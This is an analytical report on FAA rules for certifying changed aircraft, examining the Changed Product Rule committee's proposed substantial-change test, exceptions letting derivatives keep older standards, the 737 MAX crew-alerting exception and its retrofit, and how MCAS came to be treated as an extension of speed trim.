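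The committee based its thresholds on certified aircraft, design experience and "future certification projects". It set the threshold for fuselage stretch at 40 per cent, and the largest stretch among its transport examples is 41 per cent. Checking a proposed rule against real aircraft is reasonable, but the committee's members have a commercial interest in the future projects, and the committee does not explain how those projects influenced the figures.

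The structure of the test probably matters more than the exact numbers. A longer fuselage, a bigger wing and a bigger tail all count towards one characteristic, and thrust and weight together count towards another. A manufacturer could double the length, wing area, thrust and weight and still affect only two of the five characteristics. Growth alone would therefore never make a change substantial, even if the FAA measured it from the original aircraft. As the committee might reply, a manufacturer probably couldn't double an airliner's size without redesigning its systems, but the systems characteristic has no numerical threshold, so the outcome would depend on someone's judgement of those systems.

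### The 737 under the committee's test

The 737-8 is 38 per cent longer overall than the 737-100, and its maximum weight is 42 per cent above the first generation's. Both figures are just below the committee's thresholds of 40 per cent for length and 45 per cent for weight. The margins are small enough that minor choices could change the result, such as using overall length instead of the fuselage length that the test uses.

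One of the committee's examples is probably the same comparison, although the committee does not name the aircraft. The fuselage has the same circumference but is 41 per cent longer, the wing area is 40 per cent larger, thrust is 109 per cent higher, and weight is 66 per cent higher. The new features include spoilers controlled by electrical signals, which the MAX also has. If the aircraft is the 737-8, the committee must have compared it with a lighter early version, because the weight increase implies an original weight of about 110,000 pounds instead of 128,100. Whether the aircraft exceeds the weight threshold would then depend on which version from the same generation is used as the reference.

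The committee gives this aircraft two of the five characteristics, one for the airframe and one for thrust and weight. It would not need a new type certificate. The table compares it with some of the committee's other transport examples. Manufacturers developed all of these, and none counted as a substantial change.

| Main systems changes | Fuselage length | Wing area | Thrust | Weight | Characteristics affected |
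|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital autopilot, glass cockpit, electrically signalled spoilers (probably the 737-8) | +41% | +40% | +109% | +66% | 2 |
| Digital autopilot, glass cockpit, new engine controls | +17% | +37% | +47% | +40% | 2 |
| Crew of two instead of three, new pitch augmentation function | +8% | −3% | +53% | +34% | 2 |
| New tail-strike protection | +16% | +2% | +49% | +42% | 1 |
| Changes to autopilot and instruments, glass cockpit, digital engine control | +20% | +43% | +29% | +57% | 3 |

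The aircraft in the last row would be a substantial change, although it grew less than the probable 737 in length, thrust and weight. It reaches three because the committee judged that its systems had changed enough. The published description includes changes to the autopilot, flight instruments and engine instruments, a glass cockpit (one with electronic displays), and digital engine control. The probable 737 has all of these, plus a digital stall warning, a new speed trim function, revised electrical power distribution and new flight control functions. The committee describes the probable 737's remaining systems changes as "evolutionary" rather than architectural, and does not count them.

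The committee may have had unpublished technical reasons. But it counted the systems characteristic for another aircraft whose only listed systems changes were "various changes" to the autopilot, flight instruments and engine instruments. If it had judged the probable 737 in the same way, that aircraft would have had three characteristics instead of two and needed a new type certificate. The longer MAX 10 would also have only two unless its systems changes counted, because its extra length falls under a characteristic that already counts.

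The committee's description of a qualifying systems change could also encourage a manufacturer close to the limit to keep an old architecture and add functions to it one at a time. The committee's leading example is the replacement of separate systems with a highly integrated architecture, and another is the replacement of mechanical flight controls with fly-by-wire. Keeping the old architecture might be safer for some aircraft, but the manufacturer would have the same incentive when it wasn't.

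Of the committee's 37 transport examples of non-substantial changes, three would have been substantial under the new test. Another five affect two characteristics, and the remaining 29 affect one or none. The test would therefore be somewhat stricter than past practice, mainly for aircraft that both grow a good deal and get new avionics.

### How a manufacturer could move the reference

The committee and the authorities also disagreed about when a later aircraft could become the new point of comparison. In 2024 the committee wanted to allow this even if parts of the aircraft met older standards, provided that the design achieved the safety objectives of the latest ones. It argued that a ban on exceptions would discourage manufacturers from updating their aircraft before they had to. The authorities did not accept this, and the committee largely conceded in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule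 (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). Every part of a new reference aircraft would have to meet the same set of standards, fixed at a single date, although the FAA could still grant exemptions and accept other ways of reaching an equivalent level of safety, as it does for new aircraft.

In return, the committee asked for a concession on dates. An application to change an aircraft lasts only for a limited period, and if the project overruns, the manufacturer must meet later standards. In the committee's example, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 to approve an airliner with a new, heavier engine. It expects approval in December 2027 and plans to show that the whole aircraft meets the standards as amended in January 2023. If approval slips to December 2029, the effective application date moves to February 2025, and a revised standard for system safety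 applies to the changed and affected areas. Under the committee's proposal, the new reference would stay at the January 2023 amendment. Those standards would be nearly seven years old at approval, but the manufacturer would not have to show again that the unchanged parts comply because of a delay.

A manufacturer could also upgrade an already certified aircraft. In another of the committee's examples, the FAA approves a new model in August 2023 with three older standards still in place. The manufacturer later makes two more changes that bring the remaining areas up to date, and the FAA then accepts the modified aircraft as a reference.

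This arrangement addresses much of the concern about drift because each restart of the count requires a full demonstration of compliance. But one type certificate could have several references, one for each branch of a product family, so the FAA would have to make sure that a manufacturer used the right one. Under the 2026 addendum, the certificate's data sheet would identify the reference and record its measurements. The addendum also calls for FAA guidance on which characteristics to use in the assessment. Outsiders could then check a comparison like the one for the 737 without guessing which early version the committee meant.

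### Safety improvements and exemptions

If every change is compared with the original design, an aircraft that has passed the threshold for a new type certificate stays past it after any further change, however small or useful. The manufacturer might then need a new certificate just to install a better warning system. The committee found a similar problem with conversions that give small aeroplanes more powerful engines. Some of these raise horsepower by 73 to 188 per cent over the original design, which can help an aircraft climb clear of obstacles. Whether such a conversion needed a new certificate could depend on changes other people had already made to the design.

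An aircraft with a new certificate must also meet the latest rules on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. A manufacturer might be unable to meet these for reasons unrelated to safety, and so leave the older aircraft as it is. The committee also points out that companies have invested in derivatives expecting that they could keep amending their certificates.

These are fair objections, but they support an exemption for safety improvements more than they support comparison with the previous model. The committee drafted such an exemption itself, along with exemptions for changes required by environmental rules, aircraft for special uses such as firefighting, and any change for which the manufacturer applies within five years of the new rule. A final exemption covers "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA". The committee says this is meant for such things as mandatory new equipment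 and obsolete parts, but the proposed wording does not limit it to them. The FAA could therefore exempt almost any change, and manufacturers would no doubt ask it to do so.

The committee recommended further relief for existing aircraft, with no end date. A product already over the threshold, or within 10 per cent of it, could grow by up to another 10 per cent in thrust, weight, length and each other measured quantity. Its manufacturer could also ask the FAA to designate it as a new reference, which would reset the count of accumulated changes to zero, even for a design with fifty years of them. The committee accepted that justifying the designation would take additional work, but had not worked out what the manufacturer would have to do. If the FAA applied the stricter conditions of 2026 to these aircraft too, the manufacturer would have to bring the whole aircraft up to date before getting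 the designation.

The committee also wanted to put the five characteristics and their thresholds in guidance instead of the regulation. The FAA can revise guidance more easily as technology changes, but the thresholds would not be binding.

In December 2024 the committee sent ballots on the report to 25 members. Twelve concurred, eleven concurred with comments, two did not reply, and nobody dissented. The comments show more disagreement than these totals suggest. The representative of the Aircraft Electronics Association thought it odd that installing an autopilot or an automatic landing system might count towards a substantial change. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association did not want the thresholds applied to aircraft already in service. Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna aircraft, complained that changes throughout the report in the days before the vote had left too little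 time for a full review. It also warned that a literal reading of the report might not match what the members intended.

### The 2026 definition

At the FAA's request, the committee also defined "substantially complete investigation of compliance", the phrase on which the test depends. It replaced "investigation" with "demonstration", because engineers also use "investigation" for the early work of finding out how far a change reaches. The addendum defines a substantially complete demonstration of compliance as one in which the manufacturer must re-establish "nearly all" of the existing compliance data. This happens when the new aircraft differs so much from its reference that the manufacturer can reuse little or none of the data.

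This raises the threshold for a substantial change, although it sounds like a clarification. Under the FAA's current guidance, a change is substantial when "most" of the existing evidence does not apply. If 70 per cent of the evidence for an aircraft no longer applied, the change would seem to be substantial under the current test but not under the new one.

The definition also departs from the authorities' advice. In October 2025 they told the committee that the test is whether the regulator must re-evaluate almost all of its findings, even if it can then reuse some of them. The committee accepts this reasoning elsewhere in the same document, where it states that a manufacturer cannot treat an area as unaffected by a change merely because old data still cover the new conditions. For substantial changes, however, reusable data would count against the need for a new certificate, so a manufacturer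 with large safety margins in its old tests could change more of an aircraft before it needed one.

Few real projects would meet this definition. The committee's examples include a change from four wing-mounted engines to two, but its own earlier research, from 2024, casts doubt on that one. It found that the four-engined Airbus A340 and the twin-engined A330, which Airbus developed together, share an airframe, a systems architecture and much of their compliance work, and that the difference between them affects only one of the five characteristics. A better example is a helicopter that gains extra rotor blades, 40 per cent more weight and an integrated avionics system all at once. The 737-8 would almost certainly not qualify, since the FAA accepted that the changes did not affect many of its parts, which could keep their existing approval.

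The addendum would also change the order of the assessment. In 2024 the committee insisted that the FAA compare an aircraft with its reference first, and only then consider whether the change was significant. In 2026 it defined a substantial change as a kind of significant change, and wrote this into its proposed version of section 21.19. But the FAA judges significance against the existing model, and starts counting changes afresh when the manufacturer updates the standards the aircraft meets. Suppose a manufacturer raises an aircraft's weight by 9 per cent five times, and brings the affected areas up to current standards each time. The aircraft ends up 54 per cent heavier than the original. If 10 per cent remains the usual dividing line for significance, and the manufacturer changes nothing else important, none of the five steps is significant, so the FAA would never compare the aircraft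 with its reference.

The committee may not have intended this, and the addendum contains two inconsistent drafts of section 21.19. The first, given with its definition of a substantial change, compares the resulting aircraft with the reference type design. The second, given with its proposal to replace "investigation" with "demonstration", keeps the present reference to a "proposed change in design, power, thrust, or weight" and does not mention a reference type design. If the FAA adopted the second draft as written, the regulation would still not specify which earlier aircraft to use for the comparison.

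## Exceptions that let a changed aircraft keep older standards

A manufacturer that avoids a new type certificate may also avoid some of the latest standards. Even when a change is significant, section 21.101 lets part of the aircraft meet an older standard if the change does not affect that part, if the newer standard would not contribute materially to safety, or if meeting it would be impractical. Boeing cited impracticality to keep the 737's old cockpit warning system on the MAX. The FAA agreed in 2014, but Congress later required modifications.

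### The grounds for an exception

An area counts as unaffected only if its existing approval still holds. Under the FAA's 2016 guidance, a part is affected if it needs a new finding of compliance, even against the old standard. For example, adding a fuel tank and a new fuel conditioning unit changes how fuel moves and how the gauges measure it, so the original tanks are affected too. A single object can also be only partly affected. If a significant change includes a new fitting for the passenger seats, the structure of each seat must meet current strength standards, but the fabric can keep its old flammability standard.

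A newer standard does not contribute materially to safety if the existing design, or experience with it, already provides a comparable level of safety. Suppose a manufacturer adding winglets has to put a few new fasteners through the wing fuel tanks. If the fasteners have sealed caps that exceed the old lightning standard, the FAA may accept them even though they fall short of the new one. It then records the caps in the approval so the manufacturer cannot drop them later. The FAA may also let a manufacturer fit a short fuselage extension with the same seats and overhead bins as the rest of the cabin. Changes that only restore what the aircraft could do before need very little justification.

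Manufacturers can use service experience as evidence for this ground, but the data must be sufficient and relevant to the hazard that the newer standard addresses. The FAA's example is the fuel valve of an auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies power when the main engines are off. The newer standard requires an indication of the valve's position because repeated failed starts can let fuel build up and catch fire. The manufacturer keeps the old valve, which has worked more than 100 million times, and adds electronics that stop the start and alert the crew if the valve is in the wrong position. The valve's record is good evidence because the valve will do the same job as before.

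The impracticality exception applies when the newer standard would improve safety, but at a cost out of proportion to the improvement. The FAA accepts that clear criteria are hard to specify, but in its experience applicants justify the exception more easily when they and the FAA agree early that the gain is too small to be worth the effort. This may be obvious without a detailed analysis. Early agreement saves work in easy cases, but in harder ones it could replace the analysis.

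No exception lets a manufacturer use standards older than those in the baseline product's certification basis, and the FAA's final check for adequacy still applies.

### Weighing cost against safety

The FAA's guidance includes a seven-step procedure for judging whether a newer standard is worth applying. It includes a five-level scale for how well the standard deals with the hazard, ranging from compliance that removes or avoids the hazard in all cases to compliance that deals with only part of it and may have harmful side effects. The FAA warns that these ratings are usually subjective and asks applicants to document the assumptions behind them. The procedure has no formula and sets no cost per life saved above which compliance becomes impractical.

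The manufacturer then estimates the extra cost of meeting the newer standard. It may count labour, factories, materials, training, operating costs and lost revenue, but it cannot cite its own limited finances or the cost of revising compliance paperwork. It must weigh these costs against any savings, such as those from avoided accidents and lawsuits. The FAA works through the procedure for two hypothetical projects and reaches opposite results.

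| Step | Longer airliner with new landing gear | Passenger jet converted into a freighter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Newer standard | Fuel tank access covers must resist impact and fire | The interior structure must survive a sudden loss of pressure through a hole of 5.74 square feet |
| 2. Hazard | Debris breaks a cover and starts a fire | The floor or vital systems fail when pressure escapes |
| 3–4. Consequences and frequency in 200 million departures | Two accidents, one of which killed more than 10% of the passengers | Four accidents, two of which killed more than 10% of the passengers |
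| 5. Effect of full compliance | Considerable potential to remove the hazard | Removes or completely avoids the hazard |
| 6. Cost | Minor increases in labour for a new aircraft, with negligible other costs | Major modifications to the floor beams |
| 7. Conclusion | Practical, so the newer standard applies | Impractical, so the older standard applies |

The FAA does not calculate how many accidents to expect, but its figures allow a rough estimate. It assumes 2,000 of the longer airliners, each flying five times a day, or 3.65 million flights a year. At the historical rate, that fleet would have one such accident about every 27 years. The same number of freighters, each flying twice a day, would have one about every 34 years. Since these frequencies are similar, the difference in cost probably explains most of the difference in outcome. The freighter's manufacturer had also strengthened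 the floor, which should reduce the risk below the historical rate.

The FAA describes the freighter as nearly in full compliance with the hole-size standard, which is generous. The strengthened structure could withstand a hole of 3.65 square feet in the forward area and 2.65 square feet aft, or 64 and 46 per cent of the required size. This improves on the original 1.1 square feet and may well have been a sensible compromise. But if a structure that withstands less than half the required hole size can count as nearly compliant, the FAA and the applicant have a great deal of discretion.

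### The 737 MAX's cockpit warnings

Section 25.1322 of the federal aviation regulations governs how an airliner alerts its pilots to failures. According to AviationPros' *Boeing May Ask Congress To Extend MAX 10 Exemption from Safety Rule*, the current version requires alerts to be ranked by urgency, and the most urgent must reach the pilots through two senses, such as sight and hearing. Pilots must also be able to suppress distracting false warnings.

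Boeing's other airliners have the Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS), introduced on the 757 and 767 in the early 1980s. It ranks alerts by seriousness and displays a written message that identifies the fault and typically shows the pilots what to do. On the 737, lights at the top of the instrument panel give the initial warning, and the pilots then look for the details on an overhead panel of lights, dials and switches. Boeing had considered adding EICAS to the 737 at least twice before the MAX.

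On June 14, 2012, five weeks before the FAA found the 737-8 to be a significant change, a Boeing employee gave a presentation on the risk that regulators would require EICAS. In the slides, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, the employee acknowledged that many of the MAX's alerts were new or revised, so the latest standard applied to them, and that the 737's existing method of alerting would not comply. Full compliance would add considerable cost and schedule risk and significantly affect pilot training, which Boeing had commercial reasons to keep short. The plan was therefore to ask for an exception because compliance was impractical. The employee thought the FAA and EASA might refuse, but that recent experience gave Boeing a chance of persuading them.

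The programme would need help from finance staff on "how to structure our cost story" and "buy-in" from Boeing's authorized representatives, the FAA's designees within the company. Consulting finance staff was not improper in itself, since an applicant has to provide evidence of cost. Seeking the representatives' support is harder to defend if it meant getting them to take Boeing's side. The employee also described a weaker test than the FAA's. The plan depended on convincing the FAA that the safety improvement was "not overwhelming", but the FAA's guidance on impracticality refers to a "very small" improvement, and many worthwhile improvements fall between the two.

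The Seattle Times later reviewed parts of Boeing's submission to the FAA. Its article, republished as AviationPros' *Boeing pushed FAA to relax 737 MAX certification requirements for crew alerts*, describes an argument based first on service experience. By 2011 the 737 family had made 213 million departures. Between 2002 and 2011, Boeing identified three fatal accidents in which a deficiency in crew alerting had played a role:

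- In 2005, a Helios Airways crew mistook a warning of lost cabin pressure for one about take-off settings, because the 737 used the same horn for both. All 121 people on board died. Boeing added a light to distinguish the two warnings.
- In 2008, an Aeroflot-Nord captain responded to a bank-angle warning by rolling further in the wrong direction, and all 88 people on board died. Boeing added a spoken instruction on which way to roll, and an arrow on the display.
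- In 2009, a Turkish Airlines crew noticed a visual warning of low airspeed too late, and nine people died. Boeing added a spoken warning.

Boeing argued that it had dealt with each problem and that there was no reason to expect a significantly different accident rate on the MAX. The FAA's worked examples include almost the same sentence about accident rates, but use it to predict that accidents will continue unless someone addresses the hazard. In the access-cover example, two accidents in 200 million departures counted in favour of the newer standard. Boeing's three accidents occurred within ten years, in an aircraft family that had taken more than four decades to reach 213 million departures.

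The FAA's 2016 guidance also describes a manufacturer that wants to avoid a complex redesign that would make a new model differ from the rest of its family. The manufacturer has to show that the existing fleet has no history of problems with the hazard in question. Boeing applied under an earlier edition, so it did not have to meet that exact wording. But three fatal accidents are a history of problems, even if pilot error contributed to all of them. The later fixes are also relevant evidence, although they addressed three particular confusions and could not show how pilots would cope with a new one.

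Boeing's argument about mixed fleets was better. About 6,400 older 737s were flying, and Boeing did not expect the MAX to make up most of the world's 737 fleet until around 2030. Pilots would have to move between the two for years, and might confuse the warnings if the systems differed. If so, full compliance would bring new risks as well as safety benefits.

Boeing estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion in 2013 dollars. This covered the redesign and revised training and documentation for 75,000 pilots and many mechanics and engineers. Airlines would have paid some of it. The FAA's 2016 guidance allows training costs to be included, but Boeing appears to have counted changes for every 737 pilot, including those who would never fly a MAX.

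MITRE, which studied certification reforms for the FAA, later doubted the $10 billion estimate because that much money could pay to develop an entirely new aircraft. It also concluded that the FAA had no effective way to evaluate the estimate, according to AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022). This is a serious problem for the exception because the argument that compliance is impractical depends on an accurate cost estimate.

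Before the FAA agreed to the proposed exceptions, it recorded on February 6, 2014, that it and Boeing might differ over the reasons for them. It noted that a major reason Boeing gave was to keep the MAX's flight deck similar to those of other 737s, and that Boeing expected an EICAS-type system to have a major effect on the type rating and the level of differences training. Similarity and short training are not grounds for an exception and can count only indirectly, as costs or as a way to prevent confusion.

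Two months later the FAA accepted that the safety benefit of full compliance was too small to justify the cost. It excused the MAX from four clauses of the alerting standard, including the one on suppressing false warnings. If Boeing had sought an exemption instead of an exception, the FAA would have had to publish a notice and invite comments.

### Whether better warnings would have prevented the crashes

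On both accident flights, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots could not turn off this false warning, which continued throughout both flights. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also heard repeated warnings that the aircraft was too low and a loud clicking that signaled excessive speed, while lights indicated that their speed and altitude readings were unreliable. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in September 2019 that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload and make it harder to identify the right procedure.

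Some experts cited by the House Committee believe that EICAS might have reduced the pilots' confusion. MITRE went further and called the exception a "critical link" in the chain of events that led to the accidents. It argued that the alerts distracted the pilots and did not help them understand why the aircraft was diving. It also argued that a new alerting system would have required simulator training anyway, so Boeing would have had little reason to limit what it disclosed about MCAS. MCAS would then probably have become part of the training, and someone might have noticed that it depended on a single sensor.

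An FAA safety engineer who spoke anonymously to the Seattle Times was less critical of the exception. The engineer called the 737's flight deck old technology, but said it was not "totally invalid" to question a change that would have a huge effect on the industry without a big gain in safety. Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, Mike Delaney, said in 2022 that he saw no value in changing the 737's system.

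The claim that a compliant cockpit would have reduced confusion seems fairly strong, since the pilots could at least have silenced the stick shaker. It is less clear that this would have saved either flight. Better alerts would not have corrected the false sensor data or stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down, and the pilots would still have had to work out the cause and respond in time. The incentives MITRE describes could have prevented the accidents altogether, but only if Boeing had disclosed more about MCAS and the FAA or the airlines had then recognised the danger, and both steps are uncertain.

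A compliant 737 might not have needed all of EICAS. In March 2022 a former Boeing engineer, Curtis Ewbank, and a former FAA engineer, Joe Jacobsen, gave a Senate committee a proposal for a more limited upgrade that they believed would meet the rule. It would still have needed heavy investment. But if they were right, there was a third option besides keeping the old system or installing the one on Boeing's newest aircraft.

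### Congress's deadline and the retrofit

In the 2020 certification act, Congress barred the FAA from approving any new airliner model after December 2022 unless the model had compliant crew alerting. Congress expected the FAA to have approved every version of the MAX by then. The 737-7 and 737-10 were late, and by mid-2022 the FAA warned that it probably wouldn't finish certifying the 737-10 that year. Without a waiver, Boeing would have had to redesign the cockpit or abandon the model. Boeing argued that Congress had meant the rule for future aircraft, and that pilots would face new risks if one MAX had different warnings from the rest.

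By then Boeing had agreed to two improvements for the 737-10 that the European and Canadian authorities had insisted on. One was a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which calculates the angle from other flight data, giving the aircraft a third value to compare with the readings from its two physical sensors. The other let pilots silence the stick shaker. These improvements brought the aircraft much closer to the alerting standard but not into full compliance. Congress eventually waived the deadline for both models, on the condition that the improvements extend to the rest of the MAX fleet.

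On December 15, 2025, the FAA published its plan for enforcing these conditions. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops* (2025), the plan has two deadlines, both counted from the approval of the 737-10. After one year, the FAA will not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any 737 MAX unless its design includes the synthetic system and a means to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without them. The FAA will also check that Boeing gives airlines the necessary instructions in time.

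The FAA (2026) certified the 737-7 on August 3, 2026, and listed crew alerting among the areas where it had done or directly reviewed significant work itself. According to Quartz (2026), the FAA required updates to the aircraft's alerting systems, flight-control software and engine anti-ice system. The 737-10 was certified on October 20, so the deadlines fall in October 2027 for newly built aircraft and October 2029 for the whole fleet, as Ryan reported.

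Boeing expects to deliver the first 737-10 in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). In its 2020 annual report, Boeing expected the first delivery in 2023.

MITRE criticised Boeing's earlier fixes because they patched the old warning system one accident at a time when better designs were already available. The retrofit could be criticised for similar reasons, since it mainly addresses the false data and the unstoppable warning from the two MAX crashes. But it has the advantage of being compulsory. The FAA never required airlines to install the spoken warnings Boeing developed after the Turkish Airlines and Aeroflot-Nord accidents, so some older 737s may have kept flying without them.

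### Proposals to tighten the exceptions

In its July 2026 addendum, which the FAA had requested a year earlier, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee recommends that the FAA define "does not contribute materially to the level of safety" and revise its definition of "impractical". New wording could make decisions more consistent, but a general definition might not settle the questions raised by the crew-alerting case. The FAA would still have to decide whether to count costs to airlines as well as to the manufacturer, how to treat a wish to keep training short, and who should check the estimates.

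The committee also wants section 21.101 to define "additional design requirements and conditions", which the FAA could attach when it allows an older standard, to recover some of the protection that would otherwise be lost. This has clear advantages over having to choose between full compliance and none. In 2014, for example, the FAA might have allowed the old alerting system but required a way to silence the stick shaker. Congress imposed much the same condition years later, by which time it required a retrofit. However, such conditions could make exceptions easier to grant, because a manufacturer can offer a cheap improvement in place of an expensive one.

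The committee recommends that the FAA set out a process for public notice and comment on exceptions based on impracticality and on the additional conditions. The committee would put this process in the preamble to the final rule. A preamble explains a regulation but is not part of its binding text, so a manufacturer or a later FAA administrator could depart from the process more easily than if it were in the rule itself.

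MITRE had already examined a proposal to document exceptions publicly. It estimated that the FAA would need six more employees and could not identify any safety benefit. The finding on safety is hard to reconcile with MITRE's own account of the MAX, in which the FAA accepted a cost estimate it could not effectively evaluate. Airlines, pilots' unions and rival engineers might have questioned the $10 billion figure or suggested a cheaper way to comply. They could do so only if the public notice included enough detail about the costs, and manufacturers will often want to keep that detail confidential.

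## How a new flight-control function was assessed as an extension of an old one

The certification basis sets the standards a changed aircraft must meet, but the manufacturer and the FAA decide throughout a programme how closely to examine each function. They do this as they work out which parts a change affects, how dangerous each failure would be, and whether a feature is new. On the 737 MAX, Boeing described MCAS as an addition to a system already on earlier 737s. MCAS then received much less attention than a new flight-control function probably would have, and Boeing did not repeat its safety analysis after making MCAS considerably more powerful.

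### How engineers decide what to examine

A manufacturer first lists what it is changing, then identifies the areas those changes affect. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee uses the example of a new winglet, which increases the bending load at the root of the wing. The structure inside the wing may already be strong enough to need no redesign, but the manufacturer must check it again because it now carries more load. The winglet also alters how the aircraft handles, so the autopilot may need new software. Effects are harder to trace when the change is to software, because a new function can use data from an old sensor without altering the sensor.

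The manufacturer also does a functional hazard assessment, which lists how each function could fail and classifies each failure by its effects. It then shows in a system safety assessment that the design keeps each failure rare enough for its class. The usual classes and targets are as follows.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots, or slightly smaller safety margins | No numerical analysis required |
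| Major | Much more work for the pilots, or much smaller safety margins | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margins, perhaps with a few serious or fatal injuries | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | Once in a billion flight hours |

Engineers must also design the aircraft so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. The class therefore helps determine whether a function can rely on one sensor. The class often depends on an assumption about how the pilots will respond, since a failure that may be harmless if they correct it within a few seconds may destroy the aircraft if they don't.

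The FAA can set special conditions for features that the existing standards did not anticipate. In an April 2026 notice, it says its proposed conditions cover only a "novel or unusual design feature" on one model, the Robinson R66 helicopter. For lesser questions, the FAA and the manufacturer negotiate an issue paper, which records how the manufacturer will show compliance.

A feature can be novel even if most of the equipment involved is old. In June 2026 the FAA published special conditions for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200 that lets outside networks reach previously isolated electronic equipment (listed in ARSA, 2026). MCAS also connected existing parts that had been separate, letting a sensor move a control surface in a new way, but the FAA wrote no special conditions for it.

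The FAA also chooses which findings to make itself and which to delegate. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA initially let Boeing's delegated unit accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans. By November 2016 the unit had 79 of the 91 plans. It employed about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The panel thought extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed sufficiently involved, but it found that the FAA had not been sufficiently involved with MCAS.

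### What Boeing designed MCAS to do

Boeing first added MCAS because of how the MAX handled in a wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which a pilot flies a tightening turn at high speed and at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The control column has to resist the pilot's pull smoothly throughout. On the MAX, with its new engines, the resistance slackened. Boeing considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it used software instead. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the aircraft might have failed the FAA's handling requirements without such help.

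The 737 already had a speed trim system, which moves the stabilizer automatically when the aircraft's speed changes in manual flight. The FAA (2020) confirms in its review of the grounded aircraft that MCAS was technically part of this system. But MCAS responded to the angle of attack and moved the stabilizer faster. Pilots and automatic systems normally use the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the column. MCAS instead used it to change how the column felt, and the regulations had not been written with that use in mind.

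### The plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim

In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe the function. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, someone noted in Boeing's tracking database that every new "buzzword" would cost Boeing and the airlines money by changing manuals and training. The proposed solution was to look into dropping the name MCAS. In a summary sent on June 7, an employee wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact".

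The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and to describe the function to outsiders, including EASA, as an addition to speed trim. The employees consulted one of Boeing's authorized representatives, who agreed with the plan.

Boeing told the House Committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators and customers, by name and as a "new" system, and that the group had kept the name. The Committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new, so Boeing did not conceal the function's existence. But the employees chose to describe MCAS as an extension of an old function at least partly to avoid extra scrutiny and training, and the representative who approved that description was supposed to be looking after the FAA's interests.

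The description probably influenced the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by the House Committee, found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA had not made it an area of emphasis. Many of Boeing's certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and Boeing spread the description of MCAS across several of them. FAA engineers could not have learned from these documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The programme produced 88 issue papers, none of them specifically about MCAS.

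Some Boeing engineers seem to have sincerely believed that MCAS was not novel, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a function of that name. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed, because the two versions differed in important ways. It thought that fully informed FAA staff would probably have required an issue paper. It also thought that work on the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

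This is plausible, but the 787's lithium batteries give some reason to doubt it. The FAA recognised the batteries as unusual and set special conditions for them. A former FAA engineer, Michael Collins, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container, but FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit. The unit concluded that the batteries would comply without the container. After battery fires grounded the 787, the FAA made a steel container mandatory. Special conditions for MCAS would have drawn attention to it, but someone at the FAA would still have had to ask what happened when its sensor failed and insist on a better design.

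### The extension to low speed

During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight because the MAX handled unacceptably as it approached a stall with the flaps up, and speed trim alone did not correct this. The air exerts less force on the stabilizer at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. Boeing raised the maximum movement in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The programme's senior managers approved the redesign on March 30, 2016. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

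MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the original version's movement of 0.6 degrees took just over two seconds and the new version's 2.5 degrees took about nine. If the original version had activated by mistake, the stabilizer would have stopped before a pilot could reasonably be expected to respond. With the new version, it would have moved a little over one degree after four seconds and kept going for another five unless the pilot intervened.

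MCAS could also activate repeatedly. If a faulty sensor kept reporting a high angle of attack, using the electric trim switches reset the function, and it pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released them. Each activation moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so two full activations could move it five degrees, less whatever the pilot had trimmed back in between. The FAA concluded that several activations could leave the aircraft so far out of trim that pilots could not hold the nose up with the elevator alone.

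Boeing analysed possible failures of the MCAS software under Revision C of its requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed function, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

Boeing had decided not to update its analysis because it considered high speed the critical case. This made some sense, since a small stabilizer movement has a large effect at high speed. But the new version could move the stabilizer four times as far, and could do so soon after take-off, when the pilots had little height in which to recover. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each, an assumption that a new analysis should have tested.

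At least two Boeing employees discussed whether pilots might fail to keep up with MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had difficulty trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept activating, an engineer asked whether this was a safety or certification issue. A colleague did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could over time end up in "a large mistrim". Boeing did not report these concerns to the FAA, and no specific rule required it to.

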